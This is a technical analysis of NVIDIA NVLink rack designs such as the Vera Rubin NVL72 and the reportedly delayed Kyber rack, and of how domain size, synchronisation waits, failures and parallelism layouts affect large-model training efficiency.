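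Patel and colleagues discuss an idea from NVIDIA's suppliers for connecting 288 GPUs in two adjacent racks with copper. This design runs into the same limit, so either the switch chip needs more ports or some GPUs have to share bandwidth. All the evidence from suppliers points to a next switch with the same capacity as the current one, but Patel and colleagues doubt this and think the new chip will probably have twice as many ports.

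### Power, heat and repair

Current racks distribute power at about 50 volts through a thick metal bar called a busbar. NVIDIA's newest busbars are liquid-cooled and carry up to 5,000 amperes, or 250 kW at 50 volts. The Rubin rack is already fairly close to that limit.

Lockwood, who writes about supercomputer design, describes the first prototype of NVIDIA's next rack, Kyber, as a 600 kW rack that needed a second rack beside it for power and cooling. NVIDIA plans to supply Kyber at 800 volts, which cuts the current from the 12,000 amperes it would need at 50 volts to 750. Wccftech reports that the change lets the same copper wire carry 150% more power than today's alternating-current supply.

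The GPUs in a training run also compute at full power together and then drop back together while they wait for data, so the power demand of a rack this size swings sharply. The Rubin rack stores 400 joules per GPU in capacitors, six times as much as earlier racks. That would run a GPU at 2.5 kW for about 0.16 seconds, long enough to cover short pauses for communication. According to NVIDIA, the capacitors lower peak current by up to 25%.

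Repair is less of an obstacle than it was. The Rubin rack has about 1.3 million parts and weighs about 1,800 kg, so parts will often need replacing. NVIDIA redesigned the compute tray without internal cables or hoses, cutting its assembly time from nearly two hours to five minutes. Operators can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running, and the rack still works with several switch trays missing. By contrast, programs won't launch on the eight-GPU H100 board if one switch is missing. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the large cloud companies needed about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half the time they needed for the first Blackwell racks. Manufacturing the parts is still difficult, as Kyber shows.

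### What NVIDIA planned for Kyber

NVIDIA designed Kyber to double the domain to 144 GPUs in one rack, the most the switch chips allow, and announced it for Rubin Ultra, the GPU that follows Rubin in 2027. According to Patel and colleagues, the version NVIDIA showed in March 2026 has 36 upright compute blades, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and 12 switch blades with six chips each. Each compute blade is a node with as many GPUs and CPUs as an NVL72 tray, so the domain grows from 18 nodes to 36.

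The main change is that two large circuit boards in the middle of the rack, called midplanes, replace the cable spine. Compute blades plug into the front of a midplane and switch blades into the back.

These boards are very hard to make. According to a technical analysis cited by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the midplane has 78 layers, pressed together from three 26-layer boards, with copper lines no wider than 25 micrometres. According to the same analysis, cables would be worse, because a 144-GPU rack would need more than 20,000 of them. That number looks too high. The present rack has 72 GPUs with 72 wire pairs each, or 5,184 pairs, which matches NVIDIA's figure of 5,000 cables. Doubling the GPUs gives about 10,400. The higher figure may come from counting single wires or assuming GPUs with more bandwidth. A spine with 10,400 cables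 would still be twice as crowded as the present one.

A midplane is also a riskier part than a cable spine. NVIDIA builds the NVL72 spine from up to four cartridges and tests them before installation, and a faulty cartridge can go back to the factory on its own. A flaw in any of the midplane's 78 layers could ruin a board that serves half the rack.

The names of NVIDIA's larger systems are easy to misread:

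- **NVL576** now means eight racks of the present design, with 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs each, joined by optical links. In 2025 NVIDIA used the name for one Kyber rack, because it was counting the four chips in each of 144 GPU packages.
- **NVL1152** means eight Kyber racks in one domain. NVIDIA plans it for Feynman.
- **The 1,152 GPUs of the Vera Rubin POD** are not one domain. The POD is a group of 40 racks, and 1,152 GPUs fill 16 of them at 72 each. The other racks hold CPUs, storage, network switches and chips for inference. Each GPU rack is its own NVLink domain, and Ethernet or InfiniBand connects them.

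The POD's advertised scale-up bandwidth of 10 PB/s is likewise a total over separate racks. Its sixteen NVL72 racks supply only about 4.2 PB/s, so the rest has to come from the inference racks, which have their own fast interconnect. For training, the POD is 16 domains connected by a scale-out network.

### Has Kyber slipped?

On July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that the 144-GPU rack had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. It blamed the midplane, which it said "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint" (quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*).

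NVIDIA had planned a stopgap that needed no midplane, with two racks of the present design placed back to back and joined by copper NVLink, for 144 GPUs in all. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA dropped the plan after cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden". SemiAnalysis also expected the 576-GPU system to arrive late or in small numbers, because co-packaged optics was not ready for volume production. It also reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-chip version of Rubin Ultra, leaving a two-chip version with about half the performance.

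If all this is right, NVIDIA has no proven way to build a Rubin Ultra domain larger than 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis expected NVIDIA to sell more 72-GPU racks instead, and thought AMD and Google might overtake it in domain size.

NVIDIA denied that Kyber could slip to 2028 and said its product roadmap had not changed, according to Li (2026) in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. A week after the posts, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines but did not address the Kyber reports, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. The company said at the time that "our roadmap is intact".

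NVIDIA's chip roadmap could stay on schedule even if the rack is late, since Rubin Ultra can ship in 72-GPU racks, an option NVIDIA had already listed in March. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan also thought a delay to the rack was unlikely to change NVIDIA's plans for its chips.

The evidence for the delay comes from one firm, SemiAnalysis. The Next Web, Wallstreetcn and James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, repeat what it posted, so they add no independent support. But SemiAnalysis named the faulty part and gave the customers' reason for rejecting the stopgap, whereas the denial contains no such detail. Four months earlier, SemiAnalysis had still listed the 144-GPU rack in its own forecast for Rubin Ultra.

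As of early December 2026, NVIDIA does not appear to have announced a new date for the 144-GPU rack or shown that it can make the midplane in volume. Huang resigned in November, and the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in the quarterly results that "our roadmap is on track". The roadmap dates Kerravala gives, 2027 for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for Feynman, are for chips rather than the rack.

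On December 1, NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a compact version of the Vera Rubin NVL72 that it designed with SpaceX for data centres in orbit. Apart from the name, it has no connection to the 144-GPU Kyber rack.

The largest NVLink domain on sale today therefore has 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis's account is more specific than NVIDIA's denial, so it is safer to plan on NVIDIA selling nothing larger until 2028. A developer who needs a larger domain before then would have to use Amazon's, Huawei's or Google's systems and rewrite the training software for them.

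## What each added accelerator contributes inside one domain

A run that moves from an eight-GPU server to a 72-GPU rack has nine times the arithmetic capacity, but it seldom trains nine times as fast. The GPUs exchange data throughout every step, and they lose time moving it and waiting for each other.

### The cost of one exchange

Engineers usually estimate the time of a collective operation with the Hockney model, which adds a startup cost to a transfer cost:

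time = p × α + q × S ÷ B.

S is the amount of data each GPU contributes, and B is the bandwidth of its link in one direction. The latency α is the fixed delay before a message starts to arrive, about a microsecond. The method determines p, the number of messages that must follow one another, and q, the amount each GPU sends as a multiple of S. For an AllReduce across n GPUs, the ring method has p = 2(n − 1) and q = 2(n − 1)/n. In a switched domain, each GPU can send a piece to every other GPU at once, which cuts p to 2 and leaves q the same.

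When tensor parallelism splits one layer of Llama 3 70B across GPUs, the layer needs two AllReduces. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) puts each one at 33.6 MB, which matches the activations for one sequence of 2,048 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, the forward pass for that sequence takes about 3.6 trillion operations in each of the model's 80 layers. This example assumes that each GPU sustains 1,000 TFLOP/s, 40% of a Blackwell GPU's 16-bit peak, and sends at 0.9 TB/s.

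| Time for one layer, in microseconds | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 450 | 50 |
| Two AllReduces, ring method | 158 | 431 |
| Two AllReduces, direct method | 134 | 151 |
| Total with the direct method | 584 | 201 |

Going from eight GPUs to 72 cuts the computing time ninefold because the GPUs share a fixed amount of arithmetic. The transfer time does not fall, because every GPU still needs the complete activations. Each GPU sends 59 MB per AllReduce in the group of eight and 66 MB in the group of 72. Even with the direct method, 72 GPUs finish the layer only 2.9 times as fast as eight. The 64 added GPUs contribute only as much speed as about 15 would at the efficiency of the first eight. With the ring method, 72 GPUs are less than 1.3 times as fast as eight.

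Developers therefore split a dense layer over only a few GPUs and use the rest of the domain for data or pipeline parallelism, so each GPU computes for longer between exchanges. Nine groups of eight GPUs, each group processing its own sequences, keep the 450 microseconds of computing per layer. This requires a larger batch, and beyond some size, enlarging the batch further no longer reduces the number of steps a run needs.

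Raffi and colleagues tested such layouts on a GB300 NVL72 rack and an eight-GPU DGX A100. Their benchmark runs the real communication but replaces the computation with timed pauses. On the DGX A100, every layout reached over 99% of ideal scaling. On the rack, plain data parallelism on a small image model fell to 80–85% at 32 and 64 GPUs, while sharded data parallelism and pipeline parallelism held steady.

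Communication took 41 to 58% of the time in some of the rack tests, but that share is probably too high. The tests used pauses in place of computation and based their length on the GPUs' rated speed, but on one supercomputer node a real PyTorch run took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark. The researchers also list the rack at 360 petaFLOP/s, or 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is the peak with sparsity. If they used that figure to set the pauses, the pauses were half as long as they should have been.

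### Waiting for the slowest GPU

Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) found in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* that GPUs do not all start an exchange together, although the Hockney model assumes they do. The Cornell University researchers traced about 300,000 collective operations while fine-tuning four models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Qwen3 32B, and a 16B version of DeepSeek-V3. They used four or eight GPUs at a time, from the A100, H100 and H200 generations.

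The GPUs' clocks do not agree to the microsecond, so the researchers could not compare start times directly. Instead, they compared how long each collective lasted on each GPU, since a collective ends at nearly the same moment on all of them. If it lasts 900 microseconds on one GPU and 300 on another, the first GPU started 600 microseconds earlier and spent that time waiting. They call this waiting the synchronisation tax.

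With Llama 3 70B on an eight-GPU H200 domain, the first GPU to reach a tensor-parallel exchange spent a median of about 40% of the exchange waiting for the last, and nearly all of it in the worst cases. This is a share of communication time, so if communication takes a fifth of a step, waiting at that rate takes up 8% of the step.

GPUs reached the same collective hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. Each AllReduce in the worked layer takes less than 80 microseconds with the direct method, so a faster link would shorten a step that already takes less time than the wait for the last GPU.

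To find the cause of the wait at collectives, Devraj and colleagues reconstructed the chain of operations each GPU had to finish before joining one. They compared the chain of the last GPU to arrive with that of the first, and the difference predicted the measured wait almost exactly. The method also identified the right operations when they deliberately slowed some down. In 94% of collectives, the last GPU's chain ran entirely on the GPU, so a slow CPU was seldom the reason. Matrix multiplications made up 78% of the difference between the chains, and attention made up 15%.

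That result is surprising, because under tensor parallelism every GPU multiplies matrices of the same size. The waits arise partly because each GPU adjusts its own clock speed. Locking the clocks of four A100s to one frequency shortened the waits without removing them, and the low frequencies that shortened them most also slowed training by up to 14%. The slowest GPU changed from one collective to the next, so replacing one GPU would not solve the problem. A single GPU arrived last more than half the time in only one workload.

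### From eight measured GPUs to 72 modelled ones

Devraj and colleagues ran nothing on a 72-GPU rack, and none of their GPUs was a Blackwell. What they report about larger domains comes from a statistical model of the slowest GPU. It gives the average wait in a domain of n GPUs as

b × (μ + σ × (0.577 + ln(n/4))).

Here b is the standard deviation of the computing time between exchanges, and μ and σ are constants fitted to groups of four GPUs. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the domain adds the same amount of waiting. Going from eight GPUs to 72 is a little over three doublings.

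The researchers fitted the model to a four-GPU run, and it predicted well how much computing times would vary across 128 A100s in 32 nodes. This supports the logarithm, but the test measured the spread in computing times, not the wait in a single 128-GPU exchange. The researchers also chose a distribution whose extremes grow slowly, although one with more extreme values fitted their data better, so the real waits in a large domain could be longer than the model predicts.

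They then added the waits to ASTRA-sim, a widely used simulator, and ran a 72-GPU domain training Llama 3 70B at H200 speed. Keeping communication to at most 12% of each step took 3.3 times as much bandwidth per GPU with the waits included as without them. Bandwidth cannot shorten the waits, so the transfers have to fit into the remaining time. The factor of 3.3 implies that waiting takes up roughly 70% of the time that would otherwise be available for transfers. Some tighter limits cannot be met at any bandwidth. In the same simulations, growing the domain from 72 to 144 GPUs added as much communication time as doubling the bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 TB/s removed.

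The model also gives a best domain size. For a fixed total switch capacity C, the time of a step is

computing + n × Q/C + Qₒ/(n × Bₒ) + waiting(n),

where Q is the data each GPU sends over the fast links, Qₒ is the data the whole domain sends over the scale-out network, and Bₒ is each GPU's bandwidth to that network. A larger domain spreads the outside traffic over more network cards, but it leaves each GPU a smaller share of the switches and lengthens the waits. With a capacity of 518 TB/s, four times what a Vera Rubin NVL72 has in one direction, the best domain had 56 GPUs. Without the waits it had 96.

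The difference between 56 and 96 matters less than it seems, because communication time changes little near the best size. The best size also depends heavily on the workload. Llama 3 70B is a dense model, and these simulations split its layers over only four GPUs. With groups of eight and a capacity of 130 TB/s, about that of the Rubin rack, the best size was 24 GPUs with the waits and 32 without them. Even in the ordinary simulator, then, joining 72 GPUs has no advantage for this model. With groups of 16 at the same capacity, the waits did not change the best size.

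The waits may matter more with faster GPUs. From the A100 to the H100 generation, the spread in computing times shrank much less than the computing times did. If that continues, the spread would only halve when GPUs compute eight times as fast. In simulations of that case, communication's share of the step was 2.1 times as high as without the waits.

### Where a large domain pays off

Devraj and colleagues accept that a model's layout sets a minimum size for the domain, because exchanges that block every layer have to stay on the fast links. The minimum is small for a dense model but can exceed 56 accelerators for a large mixture-of-experts model.

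DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each of its 58 mixture-of-experts layers. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's training library, describes a standard layout with four experts on each GPU, so each of these layers must exchange tokens among 64 GPUs. The paper compares the time for one exchange on GB200 racks, where all 64 GPUs share a domain, and on H100 servers, where they are spread across eight domains.

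| GPUs sharing the experts | GB200 rack, microseconds | H100 servers, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 391 | 661 |
| 16 | 578 | 1,485 |
| 32 | 612 | 3,064 |
| 64 | 675 | 4,626 |

On eight GPUs, the GB200 is 1.7 times as fast as the H100 because it has twice the NVLink bandwidth. On 64, it is almost seven times as fast. These times come from HybridEP, NVIDIA's method that sends a token only once when several of its experts are on the same GPU. An ordinary all-to-all exchange on H100s takes 1.3 milliseconds on eight GPUs and 5.8 on 16, where it has to leave the server. A full forward and backward pass through the 58 layers needs 232 exchanges. If the backward exchanges take as long as the forward ones, the total on 64 GPUs is about 0.17 seconds in the GB200 rack and just over a second across the H100 servers.

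Before any optimization, these exchanges took around 20% of training time in the rack and 40 to 60% across servers. NVIDIA's engineers scheduled the exchanges of one mini-batch to run while the GPU computes another, and the share of training time spent on exchanges that didn't overlap with computation dropped below 5% on H100s. The overlap needs extra memory, and the communication code occupies part of each GPU, which slowed the matrix multiplications by about 20%.

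After this tuning, a GB200 trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,048 TFLOP/s and an H100 at 368, a ratio of 2.8. The Blackwell chip's peak is about 2.5 times the H100's, so most of the gain comes from the chip. The remaining 13% or so comes from the larger domain, the larger memory and all other differences, including cluster size (256 GPUs against 1,024). SemiAnalysis, which has tested both generations itself, warned that these comparisons are "not as simple as Nvidia would have you believe".

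*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a mixture-of-experts model, provides a cleaner comparison. During reinforcement learning on GB200 racks, the job scheduler had no information about which GPUs shared an NVLink domain, so it could split the group of GPUs that held one set of experts across two racks. The engineers made the scheduler read each GPU's domain identifier and keep every group inside a single rack. Throughput rose by 20% on the same kind of hardware. The two comparisons differ a great deal, but both suggest that a large domain speeds up training for such a model by roughly 10% to 20%.

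Developers without racks can still train these models. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training on B300 servers, where any group of more than eight GPUs has to use InfiniBand. According to the paper, NVL72 results are not directly comparable, because a rack keeps much larger groups on NVLink.

Waiting gets worse in mixture-of-experts models because the router can send more tokens to some experts than to others, which leaves the GPUs with unequal work. In the Cornell traces of the small DeepSeek model, the median GPU spent over 60% of its expert-parallel communication time waiting. NVIDIA's throughput figures don't reflect this imbalance because its benchmark forces the router to spread tokens evenly.

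*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest case for large domains. Its authors work for Lightmatter, which makes the optical links the paper recommends. They modelled the training of a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 trillion parameters on 32,768 GPUs, in domains of either 144 or 512 GPUs. The 144-GPU domains had 1.8 TB/s each way, which they treat as the limit of copper, and the 512-GPU domains had 4 TB/s over optical links. With 256 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token, training would take 2.7 times as long on the copper system.

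Part of that gap comes from bandwidth. With 512-GPU domains in both systems, the slower links still accounted for a factor of 1.3, which leaves about a factor of two for domain size. With 32 large experts and only one active per token, the total gap was a factor of 1.6, and domain size accounted for little of it.

The layout favours the larger domain because it spreads each set of experts over exactly 512 GPUs, in 32 groups of 16. A developer with 144-GPU domains would more likely put several experts on each GPU, as NVIDIA does with DeepSeek-V3, and send less traffic outside the domain. The study also uses the Hockney model without any waiting time. The larger domain's advantage is plausible, but 2.7 is better read as an upper estimate than as a forecast. The paper cites experiments on another model, Pangu Ultra MoE, that found diminishing returns beyond 256 experts. If that holds generally,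 the need for wider expert groups will level off.

### What MLPerf shows about one rack

Nebius ran the same MLPerf tests on part of a GB300 rack, on the whole rack, and on ordinary B300 servers joined by a network, which allows a direct check. The table gives training times in minutes, and the last column divides the speedup by the ratio of GPU counts.

| Test and system | 8 GPUs | Largest run | Share of ideal speedup |
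|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GB300 rack | 64.4 | 11.9 on 72 GPUs | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, B300 servers | 72.0 | 14.4 on 64 GPUs | 62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, GB300 rack | 75.3 | 18.2 on 72 GPUs | 46% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, B300 servers | 83.6 | 23.5 on 64 GPUs | 45% |

The rack was faster at every size, but it scaled no better than eight separate servers. It was already 10 to 11% faster with eight GPUs, where domain size could not matter. Both models are small enough to train in groups of eight GPUs or fewer with little traffic between the groups, so a 72-GPU domain has almost nothing to speed up.

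The modest speedups can also reflect larger batches, not just communication, because MLPerf times training to a set quality. Larger runs usually use larger batches, which need more text to reach that quality. This affects both kinds of hardware, so the comparison between them still holds.

MLPerf also has a test with the full DeepSeek-V3, where a large domain should matter more. But NVIDIA's reported record of 2.02 minutes used 8,192 GPUs, which fill more than a hundred racks, so it reveals little about a single rack. NVIDIA's per-GPU speeds are more informative. Three months of software work raised a GB300 from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s on this model, a gain of 27%, which is more than either comparison above suggests for the larger domain. Part of that work went into overlapping the expert exchanges with computation, which NVIDIA now does almost completely, even on racks. NVIDIA also credits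 the GB300's larger memory with allowing smaller groups, which reduces the traffic between GPUs.

A rack can also serve several smaller runs at once. When Raffi and colleagues filled the GB300 rack with competing jobs, nearly all of them slowed by less than 1.5%, and the worst by 4%. On the DGX A100, slowdowns usually stayed below 10 to 15% but in rare cases reached 21 times, which the researchers attributed to system noise.

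### When one GPU fails

A collective operation cannot finish without every member, so one failed GPU stops all the others in the run. *MCCL* (2026) notes that one broken network component can also halt a whole job and leave the remaining accelerators idle. A fault stops eight GPUs in a run on one server and 72 in a run that fills a rack. According to *Morphlux* (2025), when a chip fails in one of Google's TPU pods, the operator moves the job off the entire 64-chip rack.

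Most published failure rates describe very large clusters, but dividing by the number of GPUs gives a rough estimate for a smaller run. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta had to restart training of OPT-175B on 992 A100s more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours, and that a cluster of 3,000 GPUs ran for 56.6 hours between failures at best. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

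| Evidence | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures, 8 GPUs | Time between failures, 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 14,000 | 72 days | 8 days |
| 100,000-GPU estimate | 50,000 | 260 days | 29 days |
| 3,000-GPU cluster | 170,000 | 2.4 years | 98 days |

The rows differ by a factor of twelve, partly because they count different things. A restart can follow a software crash or a network fault as well as a broken GPU. *Morphlux* cites Meta's finding that faulty GPUs caused 30% of the failures during Llama 3.1 training. A run inside one domain does not depend on the scale-out network, which should make it somewhat more reliable than the table's figures. Newer chips have the opposite effect, with memory errors occurring 3.2 times as often on an H100 as on an A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

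Operators of NVL72 racks do not appear to have published a failure rate for whole racks. Racks contain cables and switch trays that an eight-GPU server lacks, so estimates scaled up from server failure rates may be too low. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that NVLink errors made up only 1.7% of failures in ByteDance's clusters of roughly 1,500 nodes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) traces most of its NVLink faults to the switches, which a rack has more of than a server.

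At the middle rate, a 90-day run would fail about three times on a rack and probably not at all on a single server. If the run saves its state every hour and needs an hour to restart, three failures would waste less than five hours, or 0.2% of the time. Faults inside one domain therefore take little time compared with waiting, if the operator can replace the broken GPU quickly. A run that uses 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs, as DeepSeek-V3's expert layout does, could keep the other eight as spares.

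A GPU that slows down can waste more work than one that fails, because nothing forces a restart. *MCCL* notes that slowdowns are harder to detect than crashes and that those with a hardware cause can last for hours. If one GPU takes 10% longer than the others and they wait for it at every exchange, a server of eight loses less than one GPU's worth of work, while a rack of 72 loses more than six.

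## Spreading a run across nodes

A run that outgrows its domain has to send part of its traffic over the scale-out network, where each GPU has far less bandwidth. An H100 can send data to the other GPUs in its server at 450 GB/s over NVLink, but to other servers at only 50 GB/s, one-ninth of that rate, through a 400 Gb/s network card.

The ratio of NVLink bandwidth to network bandwidth varies between machines. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 160 GB/s for NVLink and 50 GB/s for the network, a ratio of 3.2. In a GB200 rack, the ratio is 18.

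### One training step of a 70B model

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each 8,192 wide, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its 1.1 TB training state would nearly fill two eight-GPU H100 nodes, so this example uses four for each copy of the model. The four nodes form a pipeline with 20 layers each, and the eight GPUs in each node split its layers by tensor parallelism. Sixteen copies train on different text, using 512 GPUs in 64 nodes. In each step, every copy processes 32 sequences of 8,192 tokens, one at a time.

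Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, give formulas for the traffic. The activations for one sequence take 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 134 MB. In tensor parallelism with t GPUs, each GPU sends

8 × (t − 1)/t

times that amount per layer, counting the forward and backward passes. With eight GPUs this comes to 940 MB. Each GPU does this for 20 layers and 32 sequences, so it sends 601 GB per step.

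Pipeline parallelism sends activations only at the boundaries between servers. All eight GPUs in a server have the same activations at the end, so each can send an eighth of them through its own network card, and the receiving GPUs reassemble the pieces over NVLink. For each sequence, a GPU in the middle of the pipeline sends 17 MB of activations forward and 17 MB of gradients backward, which adds up to about 1.1 GB per step.

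In data parallelism, each GPU holds a thirty-second of the model's gradients, or 4.4 GB. To sum them across the 16 copies with the ring method, each GPU sends 8.2 GB.

| Form of parallelism | Sent by each GPU per step | Time over NVLink | Time over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, across 8 GPUs | 601 GB | 1.3 s | 12 s |
| Pipeline, across 4 servers | 1.1 GB | 0.002 s | 0.02 s |
| Data, across 16 copies | 8.2 GB | 0.02 s | 0.16 s |

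The GPUs need about 8.6 seconds to compute the step at 400 TFLOP/s each, roughly the speed Meta reached in training Llama 3. Communication adds about 1.5 seconds when the tensor-parallel traffic uses NVLink and the pipeline and data traffic uses the network. If the tensor-parallel traffic also crossed the network, the step would take about twice as long. Moving the pipeline and data traffic onto NVLink would save less than 0.2 seconds.

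The pipeline also costs idle time at the start and end of each step, which the table leaves out. Narayanan and colleagues give the idle share, relative to computing time, as

(pipeline stages − 1) ÷ sequences in the pipeline.

Here the idle fraction is 3/32, or about 0.8 seconds per step, almost 40 times as long as the transfers. Giving each server several separate blocks of layers instead of one reduces the idle time. Two blocks per server halve it but send the activations across the network twice as often, which is a good trade because the transfers take only 0.02 seconds per step.

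In a GB200 rack, all 32 GPUs running one copy of the model would fit in the NVLink domain, with room for a second copy, and only the gradients would have to be sent outside the domain.

### Which exchanges can leave the domain

Large runs usually put data parallelism on the slowest links, even though it sends more bytes than pipeline parallelism in the example. The number of bytes therefore doesn't fully determine which links each type of parallelism uses.

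*Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta assigned types of parallelism to network links, from fastest to slowest. Tensor parallelism uses the fastest links because every layer must wait for its exchanges. Context parallelism comes next. It splits a long sequence among several GPUs, which exchange data once per layer so that each can compute attention for its own part. Pipeline parallelism follows because each transfer involves only two GPUs. Data parallelism comes last because its exchange happens once per step and can mostly run while the GPUs compute.

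Narayanan and colleagues trained a model with about 160 billion parameters on 64 A100s in eight servers, varying the size of the tensor-parallel groups and the length of the pipeline. Throughput was highest with groups of eight, the number of GPUs in a server. Smaller groups made the pipeline longer and left more GPUs idle, while larger ones sent tensor-parallel traffic over the network. A poor combination of group size and pipeline length could halve throughput.

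Developers can also avoid tensor and pipeline parallelism by using ZeRO-3, which sends each layer's weights to every GPU when it needs them. The method is simpler, but it strains the network. Chu and colleagues compare the computing time with the transfer time. Each 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes, and the forward pass over one sequence of 8,192 tokens performs 16,384 operations with it, or about 8,200 per byte. At its peak speed, an H100 could perform about 19,800 operations in the time its network card takes to deliver one byte, so the weights would arrive about 2.4 times too slowly. At 40% of its peak speed, the GPU would use the weights about as fast as they arrived. The same condition applies to streaming weights from host memory, and the remedy in both cases is to process more text at once.

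When a large run's batch size is fixed, adding GPUs gives each one a smaller share of the batch. Narayanan and colleagues measured the effect on a 175B model with a batch of 1,536 sequences.

| GPUs | Estimated training time, ZeRO-3 | Estimated training time, tensor, pipeline and data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

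On 384 GPUs the two methods are nearly equal. Doubling from 768 to 1,536 GPUs brings ZeRO-3 no speedup at all.

### How large runs are laid out

The table compares a 2021 benchmark with two real training runs and a recent test on a medium-sized cluster. All four used servers with eight 80 GB GPUs. The memory column gives the smallest number of servers that could hold the training state at 16 bytes per parameter, excluding activations.

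| Model | GPUs | Layout | Share of peak | Nodes needed for memory | Nodes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1T GPT-style model, 2021 | 3,072 A100 | tensor 8, pipeline 64, data 6 | 52% | 26 | 384 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | tensor 8, pipeline 16, data 128 | 41% | 11 | 2,048 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B, 37B active) | 2,048 H800 | expert 64, pipeline 16, data 2 | about 33 to 37% | 17 | 256 |
| GPT-3 175B on SAKURAONE | 512 H100 | tensor 4, pipeline 16, data 8 | 41% of the 8-bit peak | 5 | 64 |

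All four would have needed several nodes just to fit in memory, but only a small part of the nodes they used were needed for that. The rest shortened the training time. At the speed Narayanan and colleagues measured, training the trillion-parameter model on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days on 384 nodes. At the same efficiency, it would take almost 90 years on a single node.

Megatron-LM's 2021 figure of 52% isn't comparable with the others. Narayanan and colleagues counted the extra forward pass of activation recomputation as useful work, which gives eight operations per parameter per token instead of the usual six. By the usual count, the run reached about 39%, close to Llama 3's 41%. They estimated the 84-day training time from a speed test and did not report training the model to completion.

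Chu and colleagues derive Llama 3's layout from its batch size. Meta used 16 million tokens per step, or 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. With 16,384 GPUs, there were eight per sequence, so at least eight had to share each sequence by tensor parallelism. Using more would have sent tensor-parallel traffic over the network, so eight was the only good choice. Meta then made the pipeline 16 servers long so that the model would fit in memory.

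When Meta doubled the run from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, utilisation fell only from 43% to 41%. The batch stayed the same, so each copy of the model got 16 sequences instead of 32. With fewer sequences to fill the pipeline, GPUs spent more time idle. Chu and colleagues put the idle time at 5% when a copy has twice as many sequences as pipeline stages, and 12% when it has as many sequences as stages.

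For the final phase of training, with sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta added 16-way context parallelism and reached 38%. In tests on about 8,000 GPUs, the exchanges for context parallelism held up the run for 7.6% of its time. Here too, most of the delay was waiting. About two thirds of it was spent waiting for the slowest GPU in the group, because documents of different lengths gave the GPUs unequal amounts of attention to compute. Eliminating the delay from data transfer would have sped up training by at most 2.6%.

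**DeepSeek-V3.** DeepSeek's layout breaks the rule of keeping frequent exchanges inside the domain. The experts of each layer were spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens had to cross the network in every mixture-of-experts layer. Without countermeasures, communication would have taken about as long as computing. DeepSeek's engineers made this workable in several ways:

- They limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the network once per server, and the receiving GPU forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold its experts.
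- They overlapped the exchanges with computing, as NVIDIA's engineers also did, using a method called DualPipe. It feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, which also reduces idle time.
- They set aside 20 of each GPU's processor blocks, about 15% of them, to handle the communication.
- They saved enough memory elsewhere to do without tensor parallelism.

Because the H800's NVLink is slow, DeepSeek lost less bandwidth by communicating between servers than it would have on GPUs with faster NVLink. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes these exchanges as fully overlapped with computation.

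DeepSeek's utilisation in the table is an estimate. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 GPUs. At six operations per active parameter per token, or 222 billion operations per token, each GPU sustained about 330 TFLOP/s. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, count 250 billion operations per token, which raises the rate to about 370 TFLOP/s. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so these rates are 33 to 37% of its 16-bit peak. Most of the multiplications were in 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so the rates are only 17 to 19% of that peak.

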